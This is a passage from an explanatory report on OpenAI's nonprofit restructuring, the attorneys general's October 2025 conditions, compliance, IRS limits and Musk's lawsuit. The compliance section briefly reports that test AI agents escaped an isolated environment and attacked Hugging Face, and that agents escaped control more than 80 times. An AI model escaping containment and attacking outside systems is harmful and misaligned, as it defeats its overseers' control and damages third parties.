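The $130 billion isn't available to spend either, because most of it exists only on paper. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that critics want the foundation to diversify in case AI valuations fall. The foundation has pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and technical work on AI resilience, but OpenAI declined to give a timetable. A private foundation would have to pay out 5% of its assets each year, about $6.5 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity and has no such obligation.

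The foundation's concentrated holding has done well so far. Townhall (2026), a conservative opinion site, put the company's value at $852 billion in May 2026, when an undiluted 26% stake would have been worth about $220 billion. The rise also weakens the case for the December 2024 plan, because investors kept paying more for a company that a charity formally controls. They may have cared mainly about removing the cap, or they may not expect the charity to use its power against them.

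The foundation appoints every director of the PBC and can replace them at any time, as Inside Philanthropy reported. Other shareholders could normally outvote one with 26% of the votes, so this right is worth much more than the size of the stake suggests. The Not for Private Gain campaign, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though still "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission. It noted that the nonprofit could also halt the release of a model on safety grounds.

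The weakness is that the two boards overlap, so the foundation's directors would mostly have to dismiss themselves to replace the company's directors. Some observers have compared the foundation to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a large drug company. But critics told the Chronicle that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board, so a charity can evidently keep control of a business without sharing directors with it.

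## Who can hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose

The foundation's directors are unlikely to dismiss themselves, so if the company neglects the mission, somebody outside OpenAI may have to act. Charity law gives most of the power to intervene to state attorneys general and some to the IRS, and it usually stops donors and the public from suing. Hackney thinks neither the states nor the IRS oversees charities well.

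### The attorneys general of Delaware and California

Two states supervise OpenAI's nonprofit because its founders incorporated it in Delaware but ran it from California. Delaware law governs the directors' duties, and the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice noted that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity." California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises any charity that does business or holds assets in his state, wherever it is incorporated. He is responsible for protecting the charity's assets and making sure it follows its articles of incorporation.

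Neither official has to show a personal injury to sue. They can demand documents and ask a court to block a transaction, recover charitable assets or remove directors. They can also ask it to dissolve a charity and give its assets to another one. Public Citizen urged California to do this with OpenAI if an investigation justified it. In an interview with Marcus (2026) for *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?*, Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout called dissolution the most powerful tool against corporations that repeatedly break the law. But attorneys general rarely go that far. They can usually get concessions by negotiating, because a charity planning a large deal wants to know that they won't sue over it afterwards.

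Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, in response to news reports that OpenAI planned to convert. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal. On December 6, one of Bonta's deputies asked OpenAI what its assets were worth and how it would transfer them out of the nonprofit, as Khari Johnson reported for the news site CalMatters. The deputy reminded OpenAI that its articles dedicated those assets irrevocably to its charitable purpose. Later that month, Jennings filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She did not take his side, but told the court she was reviewing the plan and could sue if it broke Delaware law.

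Opponents of the plan focused on these two officials for the reason given in the title of Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*. In the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta that April, the coalition of nonprofits and labor leaders accused OpenAI of letting people divert charitable assets for private profit. That would breach charitable trust, the legal principle that a charity's managers hold its assets for its purpose and not for themselves. OpenAI denied any breach and wrote that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions." The petitioners could not take the argument to court themselves, so they could only try to persuade Bonta, who chose to negotiate.

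The negotiations changed OpenAI's plan. Jennings's office says "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general led OpenAI to decide in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. The office has an interest in claiming credit, but it is hard to see who else could have forced the change. Musk had failed to get a court order against the restructuring, and investors wanted the charity to have less power.

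### The conditions of October 2025

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on October 27. In it, Bonta agreed not to object to the revised deal. Jennings announced very similar conditions the next day.

The foundation controls the company through Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint and remove directors. Bracy pointed out that the foundation would keep this right even if it sold its entire 26% stake. It could therefore spread its investments, as critics want, without losing control. However, the memorandum also allows the foundation's board to give up the Class N shares.

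The most important condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. In the earlier example, they should give no weight to the $1 billion that safety tests would cost investors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee must also approve the company's actions in this area, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a member of the board.

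Other terms are meant to make this oversight practical. The company must give the foundation the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides if the two disagree about what is reasonable. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

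OpenAI must also give Bonta 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change in who controls the company, in the company's mission, or in the rights of the Class N shares. He can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense. He cannot veto it, but he would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to stop it.

Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Only Bonta's office and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, so members of the public probably cannot enforce it. Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, so he could still go to court if it did not.

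OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California, a condition that has little to do with benefiting humanity. OpenAI says it generates more than $1 billion of economic benefit a year in the state. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed this promise alongside the protection of charitable assets and safety. California gains from having OpenAI there, which gives the state a reason to go easy on a charity it is supposed to police.

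### Compliance in 2026

The conditions faced a serious test within nine months. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed what was publicly known about the attack and each condition.

| Condition | Not For Private Gain's assessment, September 2026 |
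|---|---|
| The foundation appoints and removes the company's directors | Met |
| The foundation's committee can delay or halt releases | Met; Kolter testified that it had formally requested two delays |
| The company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially breached, given the July attack and other incidents |
| The company supplies the foundation with staff and resources | Potentially breached; no public sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
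| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially breached; only Altman is an employee, but most directors have business ties that might affect their judgment |
| The company reports publicly on its mission each year | Not yet due |

The evidence on safety is suggestive but not conclusive. According to the campaign, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop them. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Those decisions look careless in hindsight, but they would breach the condition only if the company's directors were responsible and had weighed something other than the mission. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the foundation's committee heard about the earlier warnings.

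The lack of staff is easier to judge, because the committee consists of part-time directors who cannot follow thousands of technical decisions without help. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at Musk's trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. His description is odd because the charity's main remaining power over the business is to overrule it on safety.

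After the campaign wrote its assessment, OpenAI met one outstanding condition, to find a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. On September 9 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* gave OpenAI little credit for this in October, because the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline and left most directors on both boards. It also pointed to directors' outside investments. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director held shares.

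The *Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, apparently because the tax return dropped the word "safely." Not For Private Gain found no public change since the restructuring, and the memorandum refers only to the certificate of incorporation.

Some of the same critics want Bonta to reopen the deal. The Economic Security Project published a coalition's request that he commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI goes public, which it reportedly plans to do by 2027. A public listing would add to the pressure for profit. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared OpenAI's structure and conduct with those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and concluded that unusual corporate structures could not withstand financial pressure by themselves.

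After the restructuring, Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI," according to Not For Private Gain. He sued the company and the foundation on November 16, 2026, but under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not charity law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, after publicly disclosing only 27 incidents.

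Bonta is asking for court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would come to only $400,000. It might instead count the number of people OpenAI misled, which could make the penalties very large. The foundation would have to pay its share out of charitable assets.

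He may have preferred these laws because they are easier to use. To win a charity case, he would probably have to prove that particular directors had breached their duties to the mission. Under these laws, he can argue that OpenAI made misleading promises and endangered the public, as he could against any business. But winning on those grounds would not establish what the charity's purpose required.

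The suit also raises doubts about how much Bonta's office learned from the regular meetings the memorandum provided for. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, redacted messages and other already public information. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

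### The IRS

The IRS gets its power from the tax exemption. It can revoke the exemption, and it can tax insiders who take excessive benefits, but it cannot replace a charity's directors or undo a sale.

Federal tax law places little weight on which charitable purpose an organization pursues. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation stopped supervising AI and used all its money to build hospitals. It would arguably be violating the purpose in its certificate of incorporation, and Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware or Rob Bonta of California could sue. But for tax purposes, hospitals can be just as charitable as safe AI, so the foundation might well keep its exemption. Even if the IRS revoked the exemption, state law would still bind the foundation's assets to their original purpose.

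Outsiders cannot make the IRS act. The Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let private parties sue over somebody else's tax exemption, and tax secrecy prevents the agency from telling the public whether it is investigating a charity. The IRS is also short of money, and in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Aprill and her co-authors warned that depleted budgets would make it hard for both state and federal regulators to intervene effectively. Even with the better funding Hackney hopes for, the IRS would still be a tax agency, and it would not be responsible for guarding each charity's mission.

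### Donors and Musk's lawsuit

A donor normally has no more right than a stranger to sue a charity that abandons its purpose, because a gift belongs to the charity once it is made. Donors can keep a right to sue by giving on enforceable terms. If a university spends a donor's $1 million check on a stadium, the donor can usually do nothing, but might have a case if the two had signed an agreement that the money was for nursing scholarships and would otherwise be returned. Even then the outcome is uncertain. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* warns that courts do not always treat gift agreements as binding contracts.

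Elon Musk gave OpenAI at least $44 million and left its board in 2018. He first sued in February 2024, arguing that correspondence from 2015 amounted to a binding "founding agreement" with Altman. An article in ProMarket (2024) took no position on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, but called Musk "surely the wrong person" to bring the claim. It added that nobody else might bring it. Musk dropped that suit in June and filed another in federal court in August.

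In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while Musk's lawsuit continued. His main charity claim depended on whether his donations had created a charitable trust, meaning that he gave the money on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. She called this a toss-up, which was not enough because judges usually block an action before trial only if the claimant is likely to win.

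Fortune (2025) reported that the judge indicated she would be inclined to stop OpenAI from escaping the nonprofit's control if Musk's gifts had created a trust. Without a trust, Musk had no standing to challenge the plan. She therefore offered an early trial on the charity-law question. Rose Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that the offer was probably an attempt to protect the public interest in what was otherwise a fight between two billionaires.

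Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, compared Musk to a parent who does not get to decide whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. The comparison fits an ordinary gift, but it does not settle Musk's case, because he claimed to have the kind of agreement that would make his gift different.

With help from Bonta, California's attorney general, Musk could have avoided the problem. The attorney general can join a private suit or authorize someone else to sue on the public's behalf. Bonta's office declined to join in April 2025, saying that Musk had not shown how his suit would benefit the public and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for himself, according to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). Musk had bid for those assets two months earlier, which made the suspicion reasonable.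 He asked again, and the office refused to reconsider, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

Musk's case went to trial in 2026, and he lost in May because he had sued too late. Such deadlines generally run from when the claimant knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong. OpenAI had openly created its for-profit in 2019, five years before he sued.

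Because the verdict rested on a finding that Musk sued too late, it did not establish whether his gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had breached its charitable purpose. It also did not decide whether the foundation received a fair price in October 2025. The verdict does not bind Jennings or Bonta, since neither was a party. California law gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable property, so Bonta or his successor might still be able to challenge the 2019 transfers until 2029.

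### Should more people be able to sue?

Musk's case supports both sides of the argument about standing. He owned a competing AI company and had tried to buy the charity's assets. If every donor could sue, a charity would have to spend money defending itself against rivals, disappointed donors and people who dislike its work, so restricting who can sue protects its mission as well as its managers.

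But the trial also produced much of what the public now knows about OpenAI's governance, including Kolter's testimony about delayed releases and many of the details about directors' outside investments that critics cited in October. No attorney general had made those facts public. If only officials can sue, enforcing a charity's purpose depends on their willingness to act, and they have many other charities to watch.

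Courts sometimes make an exception for people with a special interest in a charity, such as the residents of a charitable nursing home that is about to close. The exception does not help much when the beneficiaries are all of humanity, because nobody has a stronger claim than anyone else. The Philanthropy Roundtable has promoted a model state law that would let donors enforce the terms of their gifts. It would protect donors who had written down what they wanted, but someone relying on old emails, as Musk was, would still have to prove that the gift had any terms.

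Letting attorneys general authorize private suits is probably the better compromise. They could turn away a competitor like Musk and approve a nonprofit coalition with no stake in the outcome, and the coalition would bear the cost of the case. But an attorney general who has already negotiated a deal, as Bonta had, may not want anyone else to challenge it in court.
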